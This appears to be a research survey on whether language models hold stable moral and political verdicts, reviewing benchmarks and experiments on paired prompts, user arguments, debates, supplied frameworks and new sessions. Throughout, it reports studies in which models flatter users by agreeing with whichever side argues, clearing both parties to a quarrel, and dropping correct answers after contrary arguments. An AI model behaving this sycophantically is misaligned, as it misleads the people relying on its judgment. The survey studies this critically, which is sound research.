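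Claude models also often reply that they lack the information to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in both answers for 15% of pairs and in one answer for another 17%. Even if the judge had given all those pairs full marks, the other pairs would still average about 52, twice GPT-4o's score.

This doesn't show that Claude usually had a verdict, because the judge also treats two neutral answers as consistent, and a balanced discussion of both sides need not count as a refusal or a lack of information. The published scores don't distinguish cases where Claude took the same side twice from cases where it took no side either time.

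The effect of extended reasoning varied by model. It raised the larger Qwen3 model's score from 42.9 to 57.4 and the smaller one's from 25.2 to 49.3, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 68.3. DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before answering, scored 12.6. Models were more consistent on better-known issues, and this was also true of GPT-5 chat and DeepSeek R1, which hardly ever refused. Gupta and colleagues suspect that developers' training data concentrates on prominent controversies. If so, training may have made these models lean more firmly, or stay neutral more consistently, on abortion than on film remasters.

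### Arguing on request or changing a verdict

A model with a low PAC may still have a stable view. "Explain why you believe X" can be read as a question about the model's opinion or as an essay assignment. A student who is assigned to argue for a motion one day and against it the next hasn't changed her mind, and a model may likewise treat "you believe" as part of the assignment.

The results show some signs of this. Before post-training, GLM-4.5-Air does little more than continue the text it receives, and it always supplied the reasoning that each prompt called for. Giving GPT-4.1 web search lowered its PAC from 22.8 to 10.7, perhaps because it searched for material supporting whichever side the prompt assumed. Such a search would suit an assigned essay, but it would be a poor way to form an opinion.

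Claude's results suggest that some models distinguish between arguing for a claim and believing it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4 was among four models that, in August 2025, tried to persuade on controversial and conspiratorial topics nearly every time. Yet the closely related Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, along with Claude 3.5 Haiku, were the steadiest models on VAL-Bench. Claude models of that generation would evidently argue for a controversial claim when that was the task, but were much less willing to accept it as their own belief. The comparison is indirect because the two tests used different topics and mostly different models.

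A model may also have a real leaning that is weaker than the pull of the prompt. Suppose that, in the formula Huang uses for the effect of a question's form, the stance θ is 0.5, the pull of the prompt *m* is 1 and the gradualness *s* is 0.2. The model then endorses the claim 92% of the time when asked neutrally, more than 99% of the time when asked to explain why it believes the claim, and only 8% of the time when asked to explain why it believes the opposite. Its neutral verdict is fairly stable, but its PAC would be close to zero.

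Questions that don't assume an answer produce steadier results. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared models' answers across paraphrases and across related questions on the same topic. The models were at least as consistent as the human participants, though less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks. For GPT-4o, the difference in consistency across related questions was only about 17%, yet it scored 24.6 on VAL-Bench. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model can evidently score low on VAL-Bench and still answer fairly consistently elsewhere.

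Two additions to the test would distinguish advocacy from a change of verdict. The researcher could first ask the question neutrally in several fresh sessions to establish the model's usual verdict and how much it varies between sessions. The paired sessions could then ask for a one-word verdict before the explanation, because an essay already in the model's context could change the verdict. If the one-word verdict is the same in both sessions but the explanations support opposite sides, the model is arguing on request. If the one-word verdict follows the side each prompt takes, the prompt has changed the verdict.

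The researcher could also replace "Explain why you believe X" with "Write the best case for X". If both wordings produce answers that are equally one-sided and free of disclaimers, the model probably treats both as writing assignments. Adding "If you do not believe this, say so" to the original prompt would give a model with a contrary view an easy way to state it.

Another useful control is a claim with a known answer. If a model gives Canberra when asked directly for the capital of Australia, but readily explains why it believes the capital is Sydney when asked to, its willingness to explain contested claims is weak evidence that it has a view of them. If it corrects the claim about Sydney, it can at least reject a false assumption in this kind of prompt, though it might still treat contested claims as debating exercises.

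Comparisons between framings also need to control for answer length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* found only a weak correlation between the values that five small open models expressed in short answers and those they expressed in longer ones. The correlation was also weak between long answers containing different numbers of arguments. If a model answers the neutral question in one sentence and the paired prompts with essays, some of the difference between its answers may come from length.

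### Both parties to the same quarrel

A researcher can avoid the essay problem by having each side of a dispute ask for a judgement. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole. They took posts whose narrators the forum had found not to be at fault, paired each with a version of the same conflict told by the other party, and asked models whether the narrator was in the wrong. Across 11 models, both narrators were cleared 48% of the time.

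*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared models' verdicts with the forum's instead. The eight models approved, in 42% of cases, of behaviour that the forum had condemned. In one case, a narrator who could find no bins in a park left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch, and GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up. This comparison treats the forum's verdicts as correct, whereas the two-sided test uses them only to choose the cases.

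In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 pairs and told the models to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). In one pair, a 15-year-old asks about getting mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks about going out for a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. A model that answers NTA both times counts as morally sycophantic.

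But the two answers may be compatible. A mother can be entitled to an evening out even if her child is entitled to be annoyed about dinner. On the forum, NTA implies that the other party is at fault, and a separate verdict covers quarrels in which nobody is. A model limited to YTA and NTA can't give that verdict, so NTA is the natural answer to both versions if it judges that both parties behaved acceptably. The benchmark also doesn't count the reverse pattern, so a model that blamed the narrator in both versions would have a sycophancy rate of zero.

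The two versions also differ slightly in their evidence; the mother's, for example, mentions a cousin. As with the retellings in the previous section, some of the changes in verdict may be reasonable responses to a different account. To separate leniency from deference, a researcher could describe the quarrel in the third person, ask about each party in turn and allow the answer that neither was at fault. A model that still clears both people is lenient, while one that clears each person only when that person is the user is deferring to the user.

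Random variation does not explain most of the pattern. Klem and Peters submitted each prompt to the companies' consumer apps three times, each time in a new conversation. In 91.4% of cases, all three runs gave the same result on whether the model had cleared both narrators. A model that clears both will therefore usually do so again the next day, and each user would have good reason to think the verdict was stable.

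DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API, which developers use to send requests to a model, but in only 43.0% in the consumer app. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese origins may partly explain its greater consistency in the app, because consistent judgements can serve social harmony. This is a weak explanation for a difference between two ways of reaching the same model, unless the app's instructions reflect such values. A simpler possibility is that the instructions the company adds to the app caused the difference, though the study could not identify the cause. A rate measured through the API may be badly wrong for people who use the app.

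The two kinds of paired test can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, extended ELEPHANT to DeepSeek R1 and found that it affirmed both sides less often. On VAL-Bench, however, R1 was among the least consistent models. R1 may argue readily for either side of a public controversy but be less inclined to absolve whoever is telling the story. If so, neither score describes its consistency in general.

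### When a model declines to take sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that companies tuned their models against their own neutrality evaluations.

The companies also publish general rules for their models' behaviour. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly and not to push an agenda. Models should present the case for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, and should not change their stance just to agree with the user. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, generally not volunteer opinions on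 divisive ones, and be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one.

Under both sets of rules, then, a model may properly write two opposing essays for two users. It should not tell each of them that the essay is its own opinion. VAL-Bench prompts fall awkwardly between the two because they contain the words "you believe" but otherwise read like requests for an argument. (The Claude models in the table predate the 2026 constitution, so that document cannot explain their scores.)

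A model that gives the same balanced summary to a supporter and an opponent of rent control scores as fully consistent, but this shows only that its policy for answering is stable. Its answers would look the same whether it was withholding a verdict, leaned too weakly to choose, or had no verdict at all.

Refusals can reveal a leaning. A model might explain why sweatshops are harmful but decline to explain why they are beneficial, which is roughly how a person with a firm view of sweatshops would behave. VAL-Bench scores such a pair 0, halfway between agreement and contradiction. One-sided refusals made up 30% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's pairs. They are evidence of a view if they fall consistently on one side of related issues, but suggest an erratic refusal policy if they fall on either side at random. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to record which side the model refused, which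 the PAC score does not do.

A model can also favor one side while appearing balanced. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. The default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick won more approval on average from the liberal side than from the conservative side. Grok 4.1's did not, though its lean varied by issue. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging the disagreement, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5% on average, so lower trust in AI among conservatives can't be the main reason for the gap.

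The lean shows that these companies had not achieved neutrality in this sense. It is weaker evidence that their models hold a verdict, because readers may approve of an answer for its choice of facts or vocabulary, and a model can learn both from its training text without holding a verdict. Stray and colleagues also found lower approval for answers to emotionally or politically charged questions than to neutral ones, so a model's apparent balance may depend on how the user asks.

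Forced choices are one way to test whether a model that declines to judge in conversation still leans to one side. The models in Nikolaev's study rarely chose the neutral point when they had to place themselves on a scale. If a model that declines to judge keeps choosing the same side, even when the researcher reverses the scale and rewords the positions, it has at least a stable leaning that its refusals conceal. If its choices are inconsistent, its refusals may accurately reflect the lack of a settled position.

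## Verdicts when the user supplies arguments or an evaluative framework

The prompts in paired tests assume an answer without giving reasons for it. Users who disagree with a model often give reasons, and models then change many of their verdicts. The meaning of these changes depends on what the user added, but most experiments add several things at once.

### Four things a user can add

In the ventilator case, a user who disagrees with the model's "no" could reply with a bare opinion, such as "I think the hospital should move it", which conveys little beyond the user's position. The user could report a new fact, for example that the first patient's chance of survival has fallen from 20% to 5%. The user could give an argument, which connects premises to a conclusion, such as Cameron and colleagues' argument that leaving the machine in place also withholds it from somebody. Or the user could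 supply a standard for judging, such as "go by the number of lives saved", and leave the model to work out the verdict.

Nobody should reverse a considered moral judgement just because one other person disagrees, but a doctor who ignored the fall to 5% would be negligent. An argument deserves as much weight as its premises and logic support. When the user supplies a standard, a changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may only be reporting what the standard implies.

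Users usually combine a prediction, a standard, a conclusion and an opinion, as in "moving it would save more lives, so the hospital should move it", where the standard and the opinion are implicit. Tennant and colleagues separated the user's opinion from new considerations and found that the considerations shifted verdicts much more. Few other researchers have made even this distinction.

### Ten rounds of debate

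The experiment by Geng and colleagues mixes all four additions, but it measures their effects in more ways than most. The researchers ask a model for its position, have it debate, read or do research, and then ask again with all of that text still in its context.

They measure stated belief by making the model choose between two opposing statements. They also ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and count movement away from the model's original side as positive. To measure behaviour, they ask the model what it would do in a concrete role, such as a city official deciding whether artists without a sound permit may perform in a public square. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then classifies the reply by which of the two statements it fits better. For political questions, the model acts through simulated tools, for example by approving or denying a traveller's entry at a border.

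In the debates, two models from different families started on opposite sides and argued for ten rounds. In a second version, one model tried to change the other's mind using one of five techniques from persuasion research. Each pair of models had three conversations about each of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused on safety grounds. The table shows the share of cases in which a model changed its stated position. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

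| Technique | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate | 54.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Information | 72.7% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| Values | 60.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 41.7% |
| Norms | 62.9% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 41.1% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 29.3% | 24.4% | 38.3% |
| Elite cues | 64.4% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 42.2% |

"Information" means facts and data, and "elite cues" means reports that respected people hold the view. Appeals to values and norms are the closest to supplying a framework. They changed fewer of GPT-5's positions than the other three techniques did, but they moved GPT-5 the most on the 0–100 scale (35.6 points, against 29.4 for information).

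Neither technique really gives the model a new standard. The instructions for the values technique tell the persuader to identify the other model's existing values and present its own view as consistent with them. If this succeeds, the other model keeps its standard but changes its view of what that standard implies. The norms technique cites what most people think or expect, which is closer to a report of other people's opinions than to a principle like "keep commitments".

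The persuaders also wrote their own messages, so an appeal to values could easily include facts. In Geng and colleagues' illustrative ventilator example, one debater combines a fact, an authority and a standard by citing a medical journal as evidence that allocating ventilators by prognosis saves more lives.

The elite cues are still useful for comparison, because the opinions of admired people are weaker support than data. They changed GPT-5's position almost as often as information did, but they changed Claude's only about half as often as information did. Claude may have been less influenced by who held a view. But it also tended to refuse the safety requests and keep refusing, so this difference may not carry over to the moral dilemmas.

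After debate, behaviour changed in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude. Claude's actions therefore changed more often than its stated positions. The choice of technique made no detectable difference to behaviour (p = 0.98). This may be partly because of how behaviour was measured. In a published example about the artists, the model allowed the performance but capped the volume, required an early finish and set many other conditions. GPT-5-mini had to classify this compromise as either free expression or enforcement of the permit rules, and it chose free expression. A slightly different compromise could have been classified the other way without any real change of mind.

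### Reading without a persuader

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models change their positions after only reading, without anyone arguing with them. Six models read up to 80,000 words from each of 14 political works, half conservative and half progressive, and answered 51 policy questions before and after. Reading changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of stated positions. Claude changed 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. When the models instead researched the same works on the web, the figures fell to between 1.7% (GPT-5) and 10.8% (Grok 4), perhaps because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries rather than whole texts.

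Conservative works had larger effects than progressive ones. Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* changed 47.1% of Grok's positions and 41.2% of Claude's. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* changed 15.7% of Grok's, 13.7% of Claude's and 2.0% of GPT-5's. Of the works on the list, Rawls's most plainly sets out a standard for judging institutions, but these results are a poor test of whether models adopt that standard, because most of their initial answers were already progressive and the book gave them little reason to change.

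To test whether specific information caused the changes, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. On a subset of ten questions and three conservative works, the full texts had changed 90% of Grok's answers. The figure was still 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences blanked out, and they conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than particular facts. But 76.7% of answers also changed when Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, and 90% changed when it read only the 50 most relevant. Apparently, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book was enough to change most answers. The instruction before the questions may also have contributed. It asked the model to summarise the parts that capture the spirit of the document, so Grok may have gone on to answer as the author would.

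### What asking twice would have changed

Geng and colleagues report no control in which they asked the question again after an irrelevant task of equal length, or after no task, so they did not subtract the noise floor from any of these figures. In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng argues that the shifts are "not noise" because the statistical tests gave p-values below 0.05. But the published tests on reading compare the share of changed answers with zero. A share cannot be negative, so any randomness in a model's answers will push it above zero.

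How much random variation between runs matters depends on the model. Two independent runs of a two-way choice disagree at most half the time, so this variation alone is very unlikely to explain why GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases after a persuader gave it information. It could explain Claude's 24.9% after debate, because a model that gives its usual verdict 85% of the time would change its position between runs about that often without any debate. GPT-OSS-120B changed its position in 22.8% to 24.4% of cases under each of the five persuasion techniques. Rates this similar could mean that the changes were mostly random or that the techniques were equally persuasive.

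The choice of cases may have added noise. The researchers picked cases on which the two models took opposite sides, and these are likely to be close calls. If they selected cases using one answer from each model, some were included only because a model happened to give a verdict it usually doesn't. When asked again, that model would tend to return to its usual verdict, and the researchers would count this as a change of belief.

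Differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates within each condition, since noise should affect each condition about equally. GPT-5 changed its position 18 percentage points more often in the information condition than in open debate, and reruns alone would not produce that gap. After Grok read progressive works, its binary answers changed on 14% to 28% of the questions, but its average rating moved by little more than one point out of 100. After it read conservative works, the ratings moved by 10 to 56 points. Noise could explain much of the change after the progressive works, but not the change after the conservative ones.

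### Arguments that the user does not endorse

A model that changes its verdict in a debate may be responding to the arguments or to its opponent's persistence. One way to separate these is to supply arguments as source material while the user stays neutral. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) did this in *MILLSTONE* with 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica site that collects cited arguments on American controversies. They gave the model an issue and two positions, told it to choose one position, and supplied either no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers for each side.

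They asked each question 90 times in every arrangement, running each of six neutral wordings 15 times and reversing the order of the positions in half the wordings. This gives a good estimate of how often a model takes each side before it sees any argument. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time.

Arguments could change a verdict even when a model had given it in every run. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it. Adding one argument in favour cut its opposition to 6.7% of runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku was initially evenly split on removing historic statues. It supported removal in every run after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of runs after reading only arguments against. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one issue on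 which a single contrary argument shifted the split between support and opposition by more than 50 percentage points.

The overall scores understate how movable these models were. The five models tested on every issue scored between 5.2 and 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. But a model that always started on the "pro" side and switched completely whenever most of the arguments were "con" would score only 33, because a score of 100 would require it to reject the "pro" side even after reading only "pro" arguments.

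Supplying arguments also reduced refusals. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to choose a side on gun control in 83.3% of runs. With any arguments in the context, even equal numbers for each side, it almost always chose. Balanced arguments give little reason to prefer either side, so they probably affected whether Claude treated the question as one it should answer. It may have treated the task as assessing the texts rather than stating its own politics.

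*Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) also used arguments that no user endorsed. The prompt gave one of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass test, an online political quiz, and introduced an argument with the words "An argument in favour of/against the claim is the following". Four models (versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral) each answered ten times in each condition, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average answer moved by 0.48 to 1.44 points, depending on the model and condition, usually in the argument's direction.

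Kaur interprets this as some degree of sycophancy. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the prompt doesn't include the user's opinion and the strength of the arguments affected how often models shifted in the direction argued. The results do suggest that some of the shifts had little to do with the arguments' content. When Kaur put an argument against the claim in the same prompt as the question, Llama 3.2's average answer moved toward the claim, from −0.31 to 0.07.

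In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tested 12 models on 19 economic propositions from the same quiz. Most were small open models, and the researchers had trained some of them to lean right because most available models leaned left. They presented each proposition in three ways: alone, with a supporting argument, and with an opposing argument. They called a stance stable if neither argument changed it. Left-leaning models had stable stances in 48% of cases, compared with 58% for right-leaning models.

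These arguments were phrased as leading questions. Another model wrote the opposing ones by negating the proposition and adding a rhetorical question designed to compel agreement. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would accept both the proposition and its negation, so it would count as unstable even if the argument had no effect. Presenting the negated proposition without an argument would have shown how often this happened.

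Kabir and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for this test, so sampling noise did not cause the reversals. They separately sampled 20 answers to each proposition at a higher temperature and measured how much the meaning varied. Models generally reversed their verdicts on the propositions where their answers varied more. For the best-predicted model, a randomly chosen unstable stance had more varied answers than a randomly chosen stable one 78% of the time. This extends the earlier finding about close cases, because arguments, like rewording, more easily reverse verdicts that a model favors only weakly.

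Stable stances also resisted other kinds of pressure. Telling a model to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person rarely produced stable stances in both directions on the same topic. When the researchers trained left-leaning models to lean right, about 60% of unstable stances became stable right-wing ones, but stable left-wing stances switched much less often. A single test of a stance therefore helped predict the model's behavior in quite different tests, which suggests that at least some stances have a lasting basis.

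### When the user does the arguing

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played a user talking to the model being tested. Each conversation lasted five turns, was in Portuguese and covered one of 38 topics, many of them Brazilian. In the direct version, the user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder each turn. In the indirect version, the user argued for a side and never asked what the model thought. The user agreed with the claim in one conversation, disagreed in another and was undecided in a third. A separate model judged the final reply.

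The researchers called a model sycophantic on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who agreed with a claim and with a user who disagreed with it. The median rate across the 13 models was 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of argument. Users with a view stated it at the start in both versions, and those in the direct version also argued for it, so the 50% does not measure the effect of stating an opinion without arguing for it. The judging also differed. Models rarely state an opinion unless asked, so in the indirect version the judge looked at whether the model conceded the user's points. Someone can concede several points and still disagree, so some of the rise from 50% to 79% may reflect a looser test of agreement.

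Nogueira and colleagues measured noise by running 148 conversations twice with identical settings. The final verdict matched in 79.1% of them. The mismatch rate of about 21% makes any single result unreliable, but it is far too low to explain the main findings.

They also looked at topics on which a model had taken a side with an undecided user, and had a new user argue the opposite side. Opus 4.6, playing the user, reversed the model's position in 71.0% of these conversations. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, did so in 59.3% and 58.6%. When the model had started neutral, the strongest and weakest persuaders were only about six percentage points apart (83.6% and 77.3%). Better arguments seem to matter more when the model already has a position, although a stronger persuader may also be better at applying pressure.

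The 13 models differed widely. When the user argued for a position, Llama 4 Maverick mirrored it on 94.7% of topics, Kimi K2 on 23.7% and Haiku 4.5 on 7.9%. Haiku's figure is low partly because it sometimes took the other side. On up to a fifth of topics, it opposed the user whether they agreed or disagreed with the claim, so its verdict on those topics still depended on the user's position.

### Which topics held and which moved

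| Study | Steadier verdicts | Less steady verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues (Qwen2.5-3B only) | What benefits corporations benefits everyone; freer markets make freer people | Many of the other economic propositions, with protectionism and bottled water in between |
| Kaur | Racial superiority; penalising businesses that mislead the public; the privacy of the bedroom; discipline for children | Charity or social security; punishment or rehabilitation; pride in one's country; the need for people "above to be obeyed" |
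| Triedman and Shmatikov | Before any arguments: climate change, school vaccine mandates, book bans, medical aid in dying | Historic statues (Claude 3.5 Haiku); the Affordable Care Act (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Nogueira and colleagues | When asked: the shape of the Earth, evolution, homeopathy, same-sex marriage | Even when asked: euthanasia, online betting, veganism. When the user argued: also abortion, gun access and the death penalty |

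Verdicts on topics with a scientific or moral consensus generally changed least. Kaur attributes some of this rigidity to safety training, which would explain why verdicts on claims about race and sexuality barely changed. But some of the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested mirrored the user's position on vaccines, climate or evolution once the user argued for it.

Asking a neutral question many times evidently does not show whether a model will keep its verdict when a user argues against it. The five models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested on every issue supported medical aid in dying in 98.9% of runs, but almost every large model in the Brazilian test agreed with whichever user it was talking to about euthanasia. This is only a rough comparison, because the models, languages and wording differ.

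The studies' findings also differ on individual claims. One such claim is that charity is a better way of helping disadvantaged people than social security. Kabir and colleagues give rejection of this claim as an example of a stable stance, while Kaur lists the claim among those on which models' verdicts change most. How firmly a model holds a view probably depends on the model and the form of the argument as well as the topic.

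### Supplying only a standard

Very few experiments give a model an evaluative framework, hold the facts and arguments fixed, and measure how its verdict changes. None of those discussed here also compares these changes with the variation between reruns and then records the model's verdict without the framework.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, come closest to testing a framework supplied by the user. They gave 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 variants of the trolley problem. Each model was instructed to act as an ethics expert guided by one of ten moral philosophies and to answer yes or no to pulling the lever. The facts of each dilemma stayed the same, but answers varied considerably with the philosophy. Under altruism, fairness and virtue ethics, models often chose to intervene and stayed relatively close to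 human votes. Their answers were further from human votes under loyalty to family, obedience to law and self-interest.

This suggests that naming a standard can change a verdict without any argument for the standard. But the researchers collected only one answer for each of the 3,780 combinations of 27 dilemmas, ten philosophies and 14 models, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed on a second run. The instructions also assigned the model a role, so its answers may not reflect a change in its own verdict. We also don't know whether the models derived their answers from the standard. They could have recalled that a utilitarian would pull the lever, as textbooks often say, though recall would help less with the stranger variants about lobsters or the *Mona Lisa*.

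Studies of automated safety judges, which are models that decide whether a text is safe under a written policy, provide the control that Ding and colleagues lack. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares their verdicts on the same items under a strict and a lenient policy. Depending on the judge, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy, which should make no difference, had an effect of only 6% to 9%. The gap between these figures suggests that the judges can mostly tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones, although the paper concludes that they cannot.

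Models can evidently apply a standard they are given, and their verdicts move in the direction it implies. However, a safety judge is told to apply the policy and is not asked whether it agrees. A user who tells a chatbot to judge by lives saved may want to know what that standard implies or what is right, and the experiment covers only the first question.

When a user supplies a standard, they also hint at what they believe. *The Culture Within* (2026) separates these influences by keeping the standard's wording fixed and varying the user's expressed confidence. Its prompts name a country and state a social norm that contradicts the country's usual one. When the prompts only stated the norm, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen resisted it in about 18%, 15% and 48% of answers. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", resistance rose to 43%, 60% and 91%. Much of the norm's influence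 had therefore come from the user's apparent confidence in it. The models may have been deferring to the user, but their response could also be sensible, since a speaker's doubt is evidence that a claim about local customs may be wrong.

Users can also challenge the standard by which a model claims to know something. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers challenged leading models on five propositions chosen as likely foundations for other beliefs. The models first strongly rejected the challenges. They then conceded abstract points, such as that their confidence was "merely distributional weight", and every model eventually reversed its position or suspended judgement. This sequence suggests that changing the standard can overturn verdicts that direct objections do not. But the challenger kept adapting its arguments, so the experiment cannot show what effect the new standard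 would have had alone.

Researchers have most of the materials for a cleaner test. *Consistency Is Not Validity* pairs each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels with five ethical frameworks, from Kantian duty to care ethics, keeping the story the same. It uses the pairs to train a model to argue and does not count how often the verdict changes. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models to state their judgement, framework and reasoning separately, so a researcher can check whether a persuaded model has changed its framework or only its judgement.

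A test would also have to account for the standards models use when given none. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked recent models to label the framework behind their own verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 labelled 41% to 45% of its answers deontological (based on duties and rules). These labels may be rationalisations, but if they are roughly accurate, telling both models to maximise lives saved should change more of GPT-5.5's verdicts than Gemini's, even if both follow the instruction equally well.

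## What a new conversation resets and what memory carries over

A model that reverses its verdict during a conversation will often give its first verdict again in a new session. A model without a memory feature has no way to carry a conclusion from one session to the next, so returning to the first verdict is much weaker evidence that it never meant the reversal than it would be for a person. If a person conceded a point in the evening and denied it the next morning, we would suspect the concession was insincere, because someone who was really persuaded would normally remember.

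### Why the first verdict comes back

In Geng and colleagues' notation, the model draws its first verdict from p(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question. Suppose this distribution gives "no" a probability of 90% in the ventilator case. After the user appeals to lives saved, the model draws its next verdict from p(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *c* is the conversation so far, and the probability of "no" might fall to 15%. The conversation has changed the context but not the weights, so when the user asks the original question in a new session, the model draws from p(*y* | *x*) again.

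With these numbers, the sequence "no", "yes", "no" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 69%. The calculation depends on how far the user's reply shifted the distribution, but not on why. Sycophancy, a change of standard and the absence of any belief therefore predict the return to "no" equally well, so observing it should not make us favour any of them.

A hypothetical doctor reasons well but forgets every conversation when it ends. On Monday, she says the hospital may not move the ventilator, until a colleague persuades her with a good argument that it may. On Tuesday, she no longer remembers the argument and gives her original answer again. She had beliefs and wasn't flattering her colleague, but a flatterer with the same memory loss would have given the same three answers. To tell the two apart, the colleague would have to try something different, such as pressing a bad argument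 just as insistently.

### More informative tests

Asking the original question in many new sessions can show whether a model has a usual answer. If it answers "no" in 50 out of 50, it probably gives the other verdict less than about 6% of the time, so the first "no" was its usual answer. If the sessions divide evenly, the model had no settled verdict, and its apparent return to "no" in a new conversation was a coincidence. Even a stable answer doesn't show that the model holds a belief, since training can make an answer habitual with or without one.

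A second test is to show the model the earlier transcript in a new session, with the speakers labelled A and B, and ask whether B was right to change its answer. A model that had reversed itself only to please the user should usually reject the reversal, because the person asking no longer takes a side. If the two verdicts were relative to different standards, the model should be able to explain that "yes" follows from counting lives and "no" from some other principle. If neither verdict reflects a belief, the model's assessment should depend on irrelevant features such as which speaker has the last word. The researcher would also need a transcript in which B moves from "yes" to "no", since a model that approves of both changes may be endorsing whichever answer comes last.

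### A model's own arguments in a fresh session

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran an experiment close to the second test, but on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option, then asked the same model the question in a fresh session. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. They tested seven models on 2,052 questions from 57 subjects, at temperature 0 and with reasoning switched off.

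When the prompt did not identify the argument's source, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The average rate was almost the same for one-sentence and ten-sentence arguments. In a further test with arguments from other models, which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while which model wrote the arguments explained only 12%.

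The results show that a model can answer correctly in a fresh session and still abandon that answer as soon as it sees a contrary argument. They don't reveal a hidden second opinion, because the models wrote these arguments only when told to. The pattern of reversal and return isn't limited to contested claims, since it also occurred on elementary mathematics questions. It was least common on those, at 20.9%, and most common on questions about moral disputes, at 80.8%. The moral questions also have an answer key, so they aren't contested claims in the strict sense.

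The challenge was somewhat leading because it introduced the argument as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", and because being asked again can suggest a mistake. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test repeating the question without an argument, so some of the flips may be responses to those hints.

They did test telling the model that it had produced the argument itself when asked the same question in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. The statement didn't mention that the model had been ordered to defend the wrong option, so a model that took it at face value had some reason to reconsider, since it had apparently reached a different conclusion before. A researcher who shows a model a transcript from an earlier session should therefore conceal who wrote it.

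### Earlier judgments on other matters

A conversation can also shift a verdict when nobody has argued about the question. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) made 84,088 calls to 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, asking for yes-or-no judgments on whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. The models judged each item ten times with no conversation history, and ten times after each of several histories of 5 to 50 judgments on other items. These earlier judgments were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly divided.

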